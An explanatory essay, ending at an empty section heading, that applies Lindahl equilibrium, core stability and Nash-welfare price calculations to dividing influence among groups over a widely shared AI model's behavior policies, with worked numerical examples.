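# Lindahl equilibrium and the core when an AI's behavior is a public good

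## One AI's behavior as a good that everyone shares

Lindahl equilibrium is an idea from public economics about how to pay for something that a whole group shares, such as a lighthouse or a park. Each member pays their own price, higher for those who value the thing more, and at these prices everyone wants the same amount of it. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed this in 1919 as a way of settling taxes. The idea applies to AI because a system that serves many people follows largely the same rules for all of them, and somebody has to choose those rules. If each person contributes to the AI's behavior according to what that behavior is worth to them, is the resulting division of influence stable, or could some group do better by taking its contributions elsewhere?

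Each participant (a person or group with a say in the AI's behavior) could contribute influence instead of money. They would hold an influence share, which is a fraction of the total say, and allocate it to the behaviors they care about most. Contributing money is easier to picture, though, and economists first worked out the theory for that case.

A very large number of people already share a single model. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a little over 100 million ChatGPT users pay. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), everyone on the free and Go plans now gets the same model, GPT-6 Luna, while the other paid plans get GPT-6 Sol. These figures imply that roughly 1.1 billion people a week talk to Luna.

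Those people have little formal say in how it behaves. OpenAI sets out its models' intended behavior in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The public can send feedback, and OpenAI credits many changes to it, but no user has a definite share of the decision. OpenAI also concedes that more capable models will not solve the problem, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs between values are right.

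### Which parts of an AI's behavior are public

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A lighthouse is the standard example. One ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the next ship, and the keeper cannot limit it to ships that have paid. Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, describes the pure case as a good that is equally available to every member of the community, so that one more consumer adds nothing to the cost. He allows that the "enjoyment" may be negative, which matters for AI because a behavior reaches the people who dislike it as well as those who like it. He also calls the definition highly restrictive. Few things fully meet it, and an AI model as a whole does not, though some parts of its behavior come close.

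Refusals are the part of an AI's behavior that best fits the definition of a public good. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which users or developers (the companies that build products on the model) can. The root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Applying a rule to one user doesn't leave less of it for others, and OpenAI makes no exceptions to these rules for people who pay. The same rules apply to someone who thinks the model refuses too much and someone who thinks it refuses too little.

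Effects on third parties fit for a different reason. OpenAI can close an account, but it cannot exclude non-users from the consequences of what the model does for others. If the model invents legal threats for a landlord's letter, the tenant who receives it may be harmed without ever having opened ChatGPT. Similarly, a refusal to help with a bomb protects people who have no account.

A default behavior is only partly a public good. OpenAI describes defaults as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and it treats some as easier to change than others. Tone and style can shift with the flow of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity change only if the user explicitly asks. A default is therefore public for everyone who leaves it alone and for everyone who receives what those people produce, but it becomes a private setting for a user who changes it.

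Personal settings themselves are not public goods. If one user asks the model for a mocking "roast", the next user's conversation is no ruder, so the two have nothing to negotiate. The same is true of custom instructions and ChatGPT's memory of a person's earlier chats. Paid access is not a public good either, because it is excludable, and OpenAI does keep non-payers away from GPT-6 Sol. Computing capacity is both rival and excludable, since it runs short when many people use it at once and a company can ration it.

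Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, reach a similar mixed verdict about language models in general and call them "quasi-public goods". They grade five model families from 0 to 1 on three properties: how little one person's use crowds out another's, how hard it is to exclude people, and how far the good side effects outweigh the bad. Their Public Goods Index is the average of the three grades. Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download under a fairly permissive license, scores highest at 0.767, and ChatGPT scores lowest at 0.383.

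The index is more informative about services than about behavior. ChatGPT scores 0.50 on crowding because Zhang and Zhang estimate it from usage limits and the number of users, and 0.30 on exclusion because OpenAI charges for its better features. Neither fact shows whether the model's refusals are the same for everybody. A model can be a poor public good as a product because it is congested and behind a paywall, while the rules it follows are a nearly pure public good. The ranking is also fragile because it rests on data from 2022 to 2024 and on equal weights for the three properties. Zhang and Zhang note that different weights could put Alibaba's Qwen first. Anyone dividing influence over an AI would do better to consider each behavior separately and leave out whatever each user can settle alone.

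### Lindahl's tax and Samuelson's condition

Lindahl studied an older version of this problem, the question of who should pay for what a state provides to everyone. He built on the work of his teacher, Knut Wicksell, who held that nobody should have to pay for a public activity that brings them no benefit. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Lindahl on Public Finance* counts his treatment of just taxation, on the principle that people pay according to benefit, as perhaps his most important contribution. *Just Taxation* (Lindahl 1958), the English translation of his argument, begins with only two categories of taxpayer, one fairly well-to-do and one fairly poor. Everyone within a category pays the same price, so the problem is how to split the cost between the two categories.

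A small example shows how Lindahl's solution works. Ana and Ben share an AI assistant, and medical experts will check and correct its default health answers for $30 an hour. Both get the same corrected answers, so the checking is a public good for them. Each extra hour is worth less to them than the one before, and Ana values the checking twice as much as Ben does.

| Hours of checking so far | Value of more checking to Ana, per hour | Value to Ben, per hour | Value to both | Cost per hour |
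|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $20 | $60 | $30 |
| 5 | $30 | $15 | $45 | $30 |
| 10 | $20 | $10 | $30 | $30 |
| 15 | $10 | $5 | $15 | $30 |

If Ana and Ben split the cost equally, each pays $15 an hour. Ana then wants 12.5 hours of checking, the point at which more checking is worth exactly $15 an hour to her, and Ben wants five. If Ana's share rises and Ben's falls, she wants less checking and he wants more. When she pays two thirds ($20 an hour) and he pays one third ($10), both want ten hours, so these are their Lindahl prices.

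de Bruin, in *A dime for a jet, a quarter for a bridge*, draws the same thing as two curves, one for each party, relating the amount that party wants to the share of the cost it bears. The curves cross at Lindahl's solution. Lindahl argued that bargaining would take the parties there, but de Bruin points out the assumption behind this, which is that both have equal power and equal ability to defend their interests. A billion scattered users and one company do not obviously meet it. If an AI developer wanted Lindahl's outcome, it would probably have to calculate the prices, because haggling is unlikely to produce them.

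In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson stated the general condition for providing the right amount of a public good. Samuelson himself traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. With an ordinary private good, each buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth just its price to that buyer. With a public good, one more unit serves everyone at once, so the values have to be added up before anyone compares them with the cost:

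value of one more unit to Ana + value of one more unit to Ben = cost of one more unit

Samuelson's condition holds at ten hours of checking, where the last hour's values to Ana and Ben add up to its cost ($20 + $10 = $30). At five hours, another hour would be worth $45 to them together and cost $30, so they should buy more. At fifteen, they are paying $30 for an hour worth $15. The condition determines how much checking to buy but not who pays for it. It would still hold if Ana paid the whole $300 bill for ten hours, or if Ben did. Lindahl's prices divide the bill by charging each person, per hour, what the last hour is worth to that person.

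### What it means for a division to be stable

Ten hours of checking are worth a total of $300 to Ana and $150 to Ben. At the Lindahl prices, Ana pays $200 and Ben pays $100, so she is $100 better off than with no checking and he is $50 better off. Five standard economics terms help in judging whether this arrangement would last.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Stopping at five hours is not efficient, since Ana and Ben could split the cost of a sixth so that both benefit.

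A *coalition* is any group of participants that might act together, from one person up to everyone. Ana and Ben can form three coalitions: Ana alone, Ben alone, and the two together.

A coalition *blocks* an outcome if its members could use their own resources to get something they all prefer. If Ben had to pay $160 for the ten hours, he would block on his own, because he would be paying $10 more than they are worth to him and could buy nothing instead.

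The *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. Here it consists of ten hours of checking, with Ben paying anything from $25 to $150 and Ana paying the rest. If Ben had to pay more than $150, he would do better alone. If he paid less than $25, Ana would pay more than $275, and she would do better to buy five hours by herself for $150, which are worth $175 to her. Ana and Ben together would block any other number of hours. More generally, Kroer and Peters show in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) that Pareto efficiency is the special case of the core test in which the coalition is everyone.

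*Free riding* is enjoying a public good without contributing to it. If Ben refuses to pay and Ana goes ahead with her five hours, he gets $87.50 worth of better answers for free.

That is more than the $50 he gains at the Lindahl prices. The Lindahl outcome is still in the core because the test for blocking counts only what Ben could do with his own money, and with that money he would buy no checking and gain nothing. The test does not count the benefit he could get from Ana's purchases after walking out. A division of influence can therefore be safe against every breakaway group and still give individuals a reason to hold back, so anyone who calls such a division "stable" should say which kind of stability they mean.

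Duncan Foley gave Lindahl's idea its modern form in a 1967 working paper, published in 1970 as *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*. Foley allowed for any number of people and public goods, and gave each person a separate price for each public good. In such an equilibrium, all the participants and the producer "agree on a common outcome" (*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, 2026). Foley proved that every Lindahl equilibrium is in the core. In 1972 Thomas Muench gave an example in which the core contains many other outcomes, however large the population becomes.

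Muench's example is the more surprising of the two results because in markets for private goods, under suitable assumptions, the core shrinks toward the competitive outcome as the number of traders grows. With public goods, the core need not shrink this way. Ben's bill of $100 is one point in a range from $25 to $150, and a billion more people sharing the assistant would not necessarily narrow that range.

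## Stating the problem: what is divided, who contributes and what a group could do alone

Ben's bill for the health checking could be anywhere from $25 to $150 under three assumptions: he and Ana were buying an amount of something, they paid in dollars, and anyone who left the group had to buy their own checking at full price. Each assumption has alternatives, and some of them suit an AI's behavior better. Whoever divides influence over an AI has to choose a set of assumptions before computing prices, because a division that is stable under one set can be unstable under another.

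### An amount, a mix or a whole package

We can speak of the amount of a behavior when it costs money and people can buy more or less of it. Two examples are checking by experts and testing a model in languages that few of its users speak. Classic work on public goods is about how much of such a good to buy. Kroer and Peters, in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, instead take the total budget as given and ask how to split it among several goods.

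A *behavior mix* specifies the fraction of cases in which the AI follows each available policy, or the probability that it follows each one. The fractions sum to 1 because the AI has to respond to every request somehow, so more of one policy means less of another. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, use probabilities. In their example, half a town wants project A and half wants project B, and the town chooses each with probability one half. Only one project gets built, so half the town gets nothing. An AI answers many requests, so it can follow one policy in half of them and another in the rest, which gives both sides their half for certain.

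Mixes can also cover several issues at once. In *Markets for Public Decision-making* (Garg, Goel and Plaut, 2018), each participant buys probability for the alternatives they prefer on each issue. Someone who cares much more about medical answers than about tone can put most of their influence into medical answers. Ranking the issues by importance wouldn't show how much more one issue matters than the next.

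Mixing is a bad idea for some refusals, though. If an AI refuses to help with a bomb 60% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting an answer. A developer could avoid this by giving each policy its own topics instead of choosing a policy at random for each request, but some rules only work if they hold every time.

Other choices have no scale. Two drafts of a document like OpenAI's Model Spec may differ in a hundred places. People will disagree about which draft is stricter, and "halfway between them" means very little. In 1980 the economist Andreu Mas-Colell proposed treating public goods of this sort as a set of possible projects, with no order or distances between them. *Two characterizations of Cost Share Equilibria* (Graziano, Pesce and Romaniello, 2021) uses his approach, and its examples of such projects include laws, property rights and rules on working conditions.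 Participants compare whole projects. Each project has a cost, and a cost-sharing rule sets the fraction that each participant pays. The fractions can differ between projects, so a person who gains a lot from one draft and little from another can pay a larger share of the first one's cost.

This is the most faithful description of how a company adopts a constitution for its AI, but it makes the problem harder. An equilibrium may not exist. Participants also need to know the prices for every possible draft, including the ones nobody adopts. And Samuelson's condition doesn't apply, because it compares the value of one more unit with its cost, and there is no such thing as one more unit of a draft. The problem is easier for a developer who can break a constitution into separate behaviors and set a mix or an amount for each.

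### Two groups and three policies

Suppose people ask a shared AI to write political posts that argue for one side. Everyone comes across the posts, so the AI's policy also affects people who never ask for one. The developer is considering three policies.

| Policy | What the AI does | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes the most persuasive post it can | 1 | 0 |
| B | Declines to take a side and lists the main arguments on both | 0 | 1 |
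| C | Argues for the requested side but includes the best objection | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Group 1 holds 0.6 of the influence and group 2 holds 0.4. A value of 1 means the AI follows a group's favorite policy in every case, and 0 means the group is no better off than if the AI gave no help with these posts. Policy C is the compromise, which neither group likes best but which gives each slightly more than half of what it wants.

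The example also assumes that values are *linear*, meaning that a mix is worth the average of its policies' values, weighted by how often the AI follows each. Using A in half the cases and B in the other half is then worth 0.5 to each group, a little less than using C throughout. This assumption would fail if group 2 mainly wanted some balanced posts in circulation, because the first tenth of cases under policy B would then be worth more to it than the last tenth.

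If each group spends its share of influence on its favorite policy, both groups do worse than they could. The AI would follow A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, which is worth 0.6 to group 1 and 0.4 to group 2. Using C in 80% of cases and A in 20% would be worth 0.64 to group 1 and 0.44 to group 2.

*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) describes the same problem in city budgets that residents vote on. In its example, half the voters value only projects 1 and 3, and the other half value only projects 2 and 3. Each voter gets 3/5 if the whole budget goes to their own side's project and 2/5 if it all goes to project 3. If each voter directs an equal share of the budget to their favorite, projects 1 and 2 get half each and every voter gets 3/10. They would all prefer to put the whole budget into project 3. So besides a fair division of influence, people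 need a way to find what they would gladly fund together, which personal prices are meant to provide.

### Money or influence

Money is a useful contribution because it can pay the medical experts and shows how much a person is willing to give up. But that amount also depends on how much the person has. Ana valued the checking twice as much as Ben did, but this may be because she worries more about her health or because she is richer, and Lindahl's prices are the same either way. That may be tolerable for hours of checking, but for political posts it would give rich people more say over what everyone reads.

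Garg and colleagues point out that many democracies forbid buying political influence, and that many theorists of democracy consider it unethical. They therefore give every participant the same amount of an artificial currency that buys only votes on the issues at hand. Because prices are personal, a given issue can cost one voter more than another, and one could object that this breaks the principle of one person, one vote. They answer that everyone starts with the same budget and that the prices follow a rule, with one price for each pair of people who disagree on an issue.

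Ben could keep his $100 and spend it on something else, but a participant gets nothing for unspent influence. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on how strongly people feel compared with one another. If every number in group 2's column were ten times as large, group 2 would still have 0.4 of the influence and would make the same choices. A group that cares desperately about political posts has no more say over them than a group of the same size that barely cares, unless it can save influence by giving way on another issue. Some people will see this as a flaw, but it does remove any reason to exaggerate how much one cares overall.

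Nobody has to collect the prices, either. Fain and colleagues call theirs "purely hypothetical" because they use them only to find the right allocation. A developer could likewise ask people what they value and privately work out what each would have paid.

The shares can be equal or weighted. Kroer and Peters give each participant a budget that can represent either a weight or an actual endowment, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 could describe groups of 60 and 40 people with one vote each, or two organizations, one with more say than the other.

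Gul and Pesendorfer offer a formal argument for equal budgets. They list four conditions on a fair settlement, one of which is that people with identical claims on a fixed surplus split it equally. They then prove that only one rule meets all four, and that it selects exactly the outcomes that equal budgets and personal prices can produce. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks the claims are unequal to begin with, for example because some people are much more exposed than others to what the AI writes. The theory takes the shares as given, so if they are unfair, the outcome will probably be unfair too, even if it is stable.

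The number of equilibria depends on whether participants, when working out what they would buy at their own prices, may ask for more than the AI can deliver, such as policy B in 150% of cases. Gul and Pesendorfer rule out such requests, while Kroer and Peters allow them and require only that the final outcome be feasible.

An example from Gul and Pesendorfer shows the difference. Ann and Bob share a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, one equilibrium gives them a cake each, and another gives Ann the peanut butter cake and half of the chocolate one. Under Kroer and Peters's definition, with equal budgets, only the first is an equilibrium. This is some reason to prefer Kroer and Peters's definition if we want a single recommendation for an AI, although Ann could reasonably object that she gets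 half a cake less because of Bob's allergy.

### Four rules for what a group could do alone

A coalition blocks an outcome if it could do better by itself, so the test depends on what a coalition can do alone. Researchers have used at least four rules to define this.

Ana and Ben's case used Foley's rule, under which a departing coalition has only its members' own resources. Takahashi explains in *The Core Involving Public Goods Revisited* that this rule discourages leaving because the coalition loses the public goods that the others would have supplied. The more people it leaves behind, the more it loses.

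The fixed-budget rule applies Foley's idea to influence instead of money. A coalition with 40% of the shares controls only 40% of the mix. Group 2 could put its 0.4 on policy B and get a value of 0.4, so it would block any mix that gives it less. Group 1 would likewise block any mix that gives it less than 0.6.

The fixed-budget rule counts the other 60% of cases as worth nothing to group 2. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) has a more careful version, in which a coalition redirects its share of the decision and has to gain even if the rest goes to whatever is worst for it. This version goes back to the game theorists Robert Aumann and Herbert Scarf. The two versions agree in the running example because group 2's worst policy, A, is worth 0 to it. If A were worth 0.2 to group 2, then under the more careful version group 2 could count on 0.4 from its own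 cases and 0.12 from the rest, so it would block anything below 0.52 instead of 0.4. The stability test therefore depends on what counts as zero, and participants should agree on that before they report any values.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) mainly uses a rule that scales utilities by the size of the coalition. A coalition hypothetically chooses the entire outcome, but counts only a fraction of its value, equal to the coalition's fraction of the participants. If we use influence shares instead of head counts, group 2 would choose B in every case, which is worth 1, and multiply that by 0.4 to get a scaled utility of 0.4.

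The result is 0.4 again, and this is no accident. With linear values and no upper limits on any policy, the two rules always agree:

value of a mix that fills 40% of cases = 0.4 × value of the same mix in all cases

The fixed-budget and scaling rules differ when a policy has an upper limit. Suppose the AI can follow B in at most 40% of cases. Under the fixed-budget rule, group 2 can still fill its 40% with B and get 0.4. Under the scaling rule, the group's best complete mix is B in 40% of cases and C in 60%, which is worth 0.73. Scaling that by the group's 40% share gives 0.292. A mix worth 0.3 to group 2 would therefore pass the scaling test but fail the fixed-budget test.

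The scaling rule also guarantees a group too little when returns diminish. If the first cases under policy B matter most to group 2, having B in 40% of cases is worth more to the group than 40% of the value of having it everywhere. Kroer and Peters call the scaled version of the core "much weaker" for this reason.

The scaling rule is still used because it works where the fixed-budget rule is hard to state. Suppose an AI needs exactly one rule on each of ten issues. A coalition with 40% of the influence might claim four of the issues, but it is unclear which four, and the AI still needs rules on the other six. Fain, Munagala and Shah note that endowments are difficult to define under such constraints. The scaling rule only requires multiplying a value by 0.4, which is always possible. For a behavior mix, though, the fixed-budget rule is easy to state and protects groups better, so it seems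 the better choice.

Under the fourth rule, a coalition pays a set fraction of the cost of whatever project it wants. Graziano and colleagues adopt this rule because a public good costs less per head in a larger population, so small coalitions are weak if they have to pay the full cost themselves. A *contribution measure* sets the fraction for each coalition and each project. A coalition's fraction is the sum of its members' fractions, and everyone together pays the full cost. The fractions need not be proportional to the coalition's size.

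Suppose the schedule charges Ben a third of the cost of any checking he wants, and Ana two thirds. Acting alone, Ben could then get ten hours for $100 and Ana could get them for $200, so each would block any higher bill for those hours. The stable range for Ben's bill shrinks from $25–$150 to exactly $100.

But that result depends on choosing the right fractions. If the schedule charges Ana and Ben half each, Ana could get 12.5 hours by herself and gain $156.25. Together they can gain at most $150 from the checking, so Ben would have to lose money to keep Ana from leaving. He would block any such outcome, so no outcome is stable.

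The same problem appears with influence. If group 2 had to cover only 0.4 of the cost of every policy, its influence would be enough to secure policy B in all cases, and group 1's would be enough to secure policy A in all cases. No mix of the two policies can satisfy both groups. The share a group must cover therefore has to vary by policy. But if group 2 must cover the full cost of B, because only group 2 wants it, its influence again secures B in only 0.4 of cases. A contribution measure is useful when people already agree on who should cover the cost of each policy. If they don't, using the stability test means assuming an answer to the question they are arguing about.

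### What leaving a shared AI would involve

In practice, a group acting alone could train its own model or adopt an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it could not take away 40% of ChatGPT.

Training a model from scratch is close to what Foley had in mind, because the group pays the full cost and loses every improvement that other people's money would have bought. Foley's rule fits open-weight models less well, because outsiders paid for the training. But the weights are already public and would stay public no matter who left, so it makes sense to count them among the resources every coalition starts with.

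Open-weight models are a strong fallback. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far each open-weight model lagged by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the true gap could be larger because labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

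The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. So a group that left today would get a model about as good as the best public ones of last summer or early autumn, and could retrain it to follow the group's preferred policy. The group would still need hardware to run the model. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which suggests around three trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold.

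How much a group gains by leaving depends on whose conversations it cares about. Suppose the members of group 2 care only about the replies they get themselves, and an open-weight model that follows policy B is worth 0.9 to them after allowing for its lower quality. Then they should leave, because a shared AI that always follows C gives them only 0.55. Group 1 could make the same calculation. But if each group cares only about its own replies, the AI's behavior is a private setting rather than a public good.

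Political posts are different because the members of group 2 also read what everyone else's AI writes. Suppose they request 40% of the posts and care about all posts equally. If they leave, their own 40% follow policy B, while group 1 can use policy A for the other 60%. Leaving is then worth 0.4 to group 2, or 0.36 if the replacement model is a tenth worse. The fixed-budget rule gives almost the same value, so for behavior that widely affects other people, the rule can be a reasonably accurate description of what a group would get by leaving, as well as a standard of fairness.

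The match no longer holds when a group's share of the influence differs from its share of the use. If group 2 requested only 10% of the posts, leaving would be worth at most 0.1 to it, so its threat to leave would be weak. The fixed-budget rule would still entitle it to 0.4. A developer who adopts that rule therefore promises some groups more than they could get by leaving, and would need a reason other than fear of losing them to keep that promise.

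## Computing the personal prices

A developer can compute the personal prices with simple arithmetic after settling the shares, the policies and what each policy is worth to each group. For the political posts, these prices lead to a mix in which the AI writes the most persuasive post it can (policy A) in one ninth of cases and includes the best objection (policy C) in the other eight ninths. It never uses the neutral list of arguments (policy B), although B is group 2's favorite. The calculation is simple because values are linear and no policy has an upper limit, meaning the AI could follow any one of them in every case.

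### What counts as an equilibrium

Suppose that following a policy in every case costs 1 unit of influence, so following it in a tenth of cases costs 0.1. The influence shares also sum to 1, so the participants together can pay for exactly one complete mix. Kroer and Peters, in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, define a Lindahl equilibrium as a mix and a set of personal prices that meet three conditions:

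1. Every participant can afford the mix. At their own prices, it costs them no more than their share.
2. No participant could use their share, at their own prices, to buy anything they like better.
3. The participants' prices for each behavior in the mix sum to 1, which is its cost. For a behavior outside the mix, they sum to 1 or less.

In an ordinary market, everyone faces the same prices and buys different things. Here everyone faces different prices and settles for the same thing.

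The requirement that prices sum to cost is Samuelson's condition again, as when Ana's $20 and Ben's $10 covered a $30 hour of checking. Kroer and Peters call it profit maximization and admit that it is harder to interpret than the other two requirements. One way to read it is to imagine a producer who collects everyone's prices and pays 1 for each unit of behavior. The producer would want to supply an unlimited amount of any behavior whose prices summed to more than 1, and none if they summed to less.

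### Why such prices exist

Foley proved that some set of prices meets all three conditions. His proof turns the public good into private ones. For example, policy C becomes two separate goods, "policy C as group 1 receives it" and "policy C as group 2 receives it", each with only one possible buyer. The producer has to make both together in equal amounts, much as a sheep farmer gets wool and mutton from the same animal. Each good has its own price, and the two prices together have to cover the cost of making both.

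A Lindahl equilibrium is then an ordinary competitive equilibrium in this invented market. In *An economic approach to social choice*, Bergstrom and Rader extend this equivalence to games and societies in general, and conclude that existing theorems about competitive equilibrium also apply to those games and societies.

Those theorems typically rely on a fixed-point argument. Roughly, a rule takes any list of prices and returns a corrected one, with higher prices for whatever people want more of than the producer supplies. If small changes in the prices lead to only small changes in the correction, then the rule must leave some list unchanged, and those prices need no correction. The argument proves that this list exists but doesn't show how to find it, because applying the rule repeatedly may cycle without reaching it. Fain and colleagues make this complaint about Foley's proof, which they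 say does not lend itself to efficient computation. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters were surprised that no simple existence proof seemed to be available for such a standard topic.

Foley's theorem also assumes that everyone always wants more of every good. Group 2 gets nothing from policy A, so the theorem doesn't cover the political posts. But when values are linear and there are no upper limits, a method exists that both proves there is an equilibrium and finds it.

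### Maximizing a product

*Nash welfare* is the product of the participants' utilities, each raised to the power of that participant's influence share. For the political posts it is

Nash welfare = (group 1's utility)^0.6 × (group 2's utility)^0.4

The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 proposed maximizing a product of this kind as the solution to a bargaining problem. Maximizing a product protects people with low utility better than maximizing a sum does, because the product is zero if any participant has zero utility.

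Fain and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, a mix is a Lindahl equilibrium exactly when it maximizes Nash welfare. Such a mix always exists, so a Lindahl equilibrium does too. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, add that if several mixes tie for the maximum, each participant is as well off under one as under any other, so it doesn't matter to any participant which one the developer chooses.

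The proof is short, and it also yields the formula for the prices. Suppose we already had the equilibrium. Each participant spends only on behaviors that give them the most value per unit of influence, so this ratio has to be the same for everything they pay for. Group 1 values A at 1 and C at 0.55, so its price for C must be 0.55 times its price for A. In other words, a participant's prices are proportional to their values, and only the scale is missing. The scale comes from the budget. Unspent influence is worthless, so each participant spends their whole share on the mix, which gives

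p_ij = B_i × v_ij / u_i(x)

Here p_ij is participant i's price for behavior j, B_i is their influence share (unrelated to policy B), v_ij is the value they would get if the AI always followed behavior j, and u_i(x) is the value they get from the actual mix x.

The formula isn't enough by itself, because u_i(x) depends on the mix we are trying to find. This is where the product helps. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing its logarithm:

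sum over participants of B_i × log u_i(x)

If the AI follows behavior j slightly more often, this sum rises at the rate

sum over participants of B_i × v_ij / u_i(x)

which is everyone's prices for j added together. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every behavior in the mix, since otherwise the AI could raise the product by moving some cases from one behavior to another. For the same reason, no behavior outside the mix can have a higher rate.

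The common rate has to be 1. Multiplying each behavior's rate by its fraction of the mix and adding up the results gives the participants' total spending, which equals the sum of their shares, 1. So the prices sum to cost, as the third condition requires. Everyone can afford the mix because the formula makes each participant's bill equal to their share. And because a participant's prices are proportional to their values, everything they could buy with their whole share is worth the same to them, so nothing they can afford is worth more to them than the mix.

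The product rule also works when values are not strictly linear, as long as doubling the amount of everything would double everyone's utility. One behavior can still become less valuable relative to the others as the AI uses it more. For a broader class of values, Fain and colleagues replace the product with a different function that a computer can also maximize efficiently. Their condition is, in effect, that the value of a behavior keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of its amount, which excludes people who want some of a behavior but have no use for more. Upper limits on behaviors also break the link with Nash welfare and require a different calculation.

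### The answer for the political posts

Suppose for now that the mix contains only A and C. Only group 1 values A, so it has to pay the full price of 1. The formula gives that price as 0.6 × 1 / u_1, so group 1's utility must be 0.6. Its price for C is then 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for group 2 to pay. Group 2's price for C is 0.4 × 0.55 / u_2, so its utility must be 0.489.

Group 2 gets all of its utility from C, at 0.55 per case, so C must fill 0.489 / 0.55 = 8/9 of cases. A gets the remaining 1/9. This mix gives group 1 a utility of 0.111 + 0.489 = 0.6, as it should.

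| Policy | Fraction of cases | Price to group 1 | Price to group 2 | Sum of prices | Group 1's contribution | Group 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.111 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.889 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.489 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Leaving out B was correct. By the formula, group 2 would pay 0.818 for it and group 1 would pay nothing, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. (For a policy outside the mix, the conditions don't fix the prices completely. Any price for B between 0.818 and 1 would keep group 2 from buying it.)

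Group 1 may feel that it got a poor deal, because all the gains from cooperating go to group 2. Group 1 puts most of its influence into the compromise but still gets only 0.6, the same as if each group had spent its share on its favorite policy, while group 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.489. Group 1 is the only one paying for A, so its price for A is 1. It could always spend its 0.6 share on A in 60% of cases and get 0.6, and at equilibrium nothing else it could buy is worth more. At those prices, group 1 is therefore content with the mix but doesn't prefer it to spending its whole share on A.

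The product still explains the outcome. Compared with using C in 80% of cases and A in 20%, the Lindahl mix lowers group 1's utility by about 6% and raises group 2's by 11%. The gain is larger than the loss even when the percentages are weighted by influence shares. Nash welfare compares proportional changes, so it favors whichever group is getting less relative to its own scale of values.

The fractions are usually less simple than ninths. Kroer and Peters describe an example with four participants with equal shares and three projects, where the equilibrium amount of one project is (7 − √17)/16, or about 0.18. This number can't be written exactly as a fraction of whole numbers, even though all the values in the example are 0 or 1. A computer therefore has to approximate the answer, but it can do so as closely as the developer likes.

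### Weights in an AI's objective

One way to make an AI serve several groups is to have it maximize a weighted sum. The AI scores each option by multiplying its value to each group by that group's weight and adding up the results, and then picks the option with the highest score. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the Lindahl solution implies a particular choice:

weight of participant i = B_i / u_i(x)

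For the political posts, the weights are 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 for group 1 and 0.4 / 0.489 = 0.818 for group 2. Group 2 has two thirds of group 1's influence but more than four fifths of group 1's weight, because it gets less value from the mix. If group 2's reported values were ten times as large, its weight would be a tenth as large, so the units in which people report their values cancel out.

With these weights, a policy's score is the sum of its prices. A scores 1, C scores 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, and B scores 0.818. So the AI would never choose B, but it would be indifferent among A, C, and any mix of the two. It could therefore follow A in every case, which would leave group 2 with nothing.

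Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because no fixed weights make the AI prefer a mix of one ninth and eight ninths to everything else. If group 2's weight were 0.826, the AI would always choose C, and if it were 0.81, the AI would always choose A. A developer who works out fair weights once and then trains a model to maximize the weighted sum could therefore end up with a model that scores perfectly but ignores one of the groups.

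The developer can avoid this problem by specifying the mix directly or by recalculating the weights as the AI's behavior changes. If the AI drifts until it uses A in 20% of cases and C in 80%, group 1's utility rises to 0.64 and group 2's falls to 0.44, so the weights become 0.94 and 0.91. C then scores 1.02 and A scores 0.94, which pushes the AI back toward C. Maximizing Nash welfare directly has the same effect, because the logarithm makes each further gain to a group count for less.

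The weights can also be used to test whether a proposed mix is right. Cookson and colleagues call a mix *proportionally fair* if, under any other mix, the ratio of each participant's utility to their utility under the proposed mix would average no more than 1. Their definition assumes equal shares, but a weighted average extends it to unequal ones. The idea comes from Frank Kelly's work on sharing capacity in communication networks, and for linear values the proportionally fair mix is the Lindahl mix. To apply the test, a developer only needs to add up each policy's personal prices and check that no total exceeds 1.

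### Proportional response

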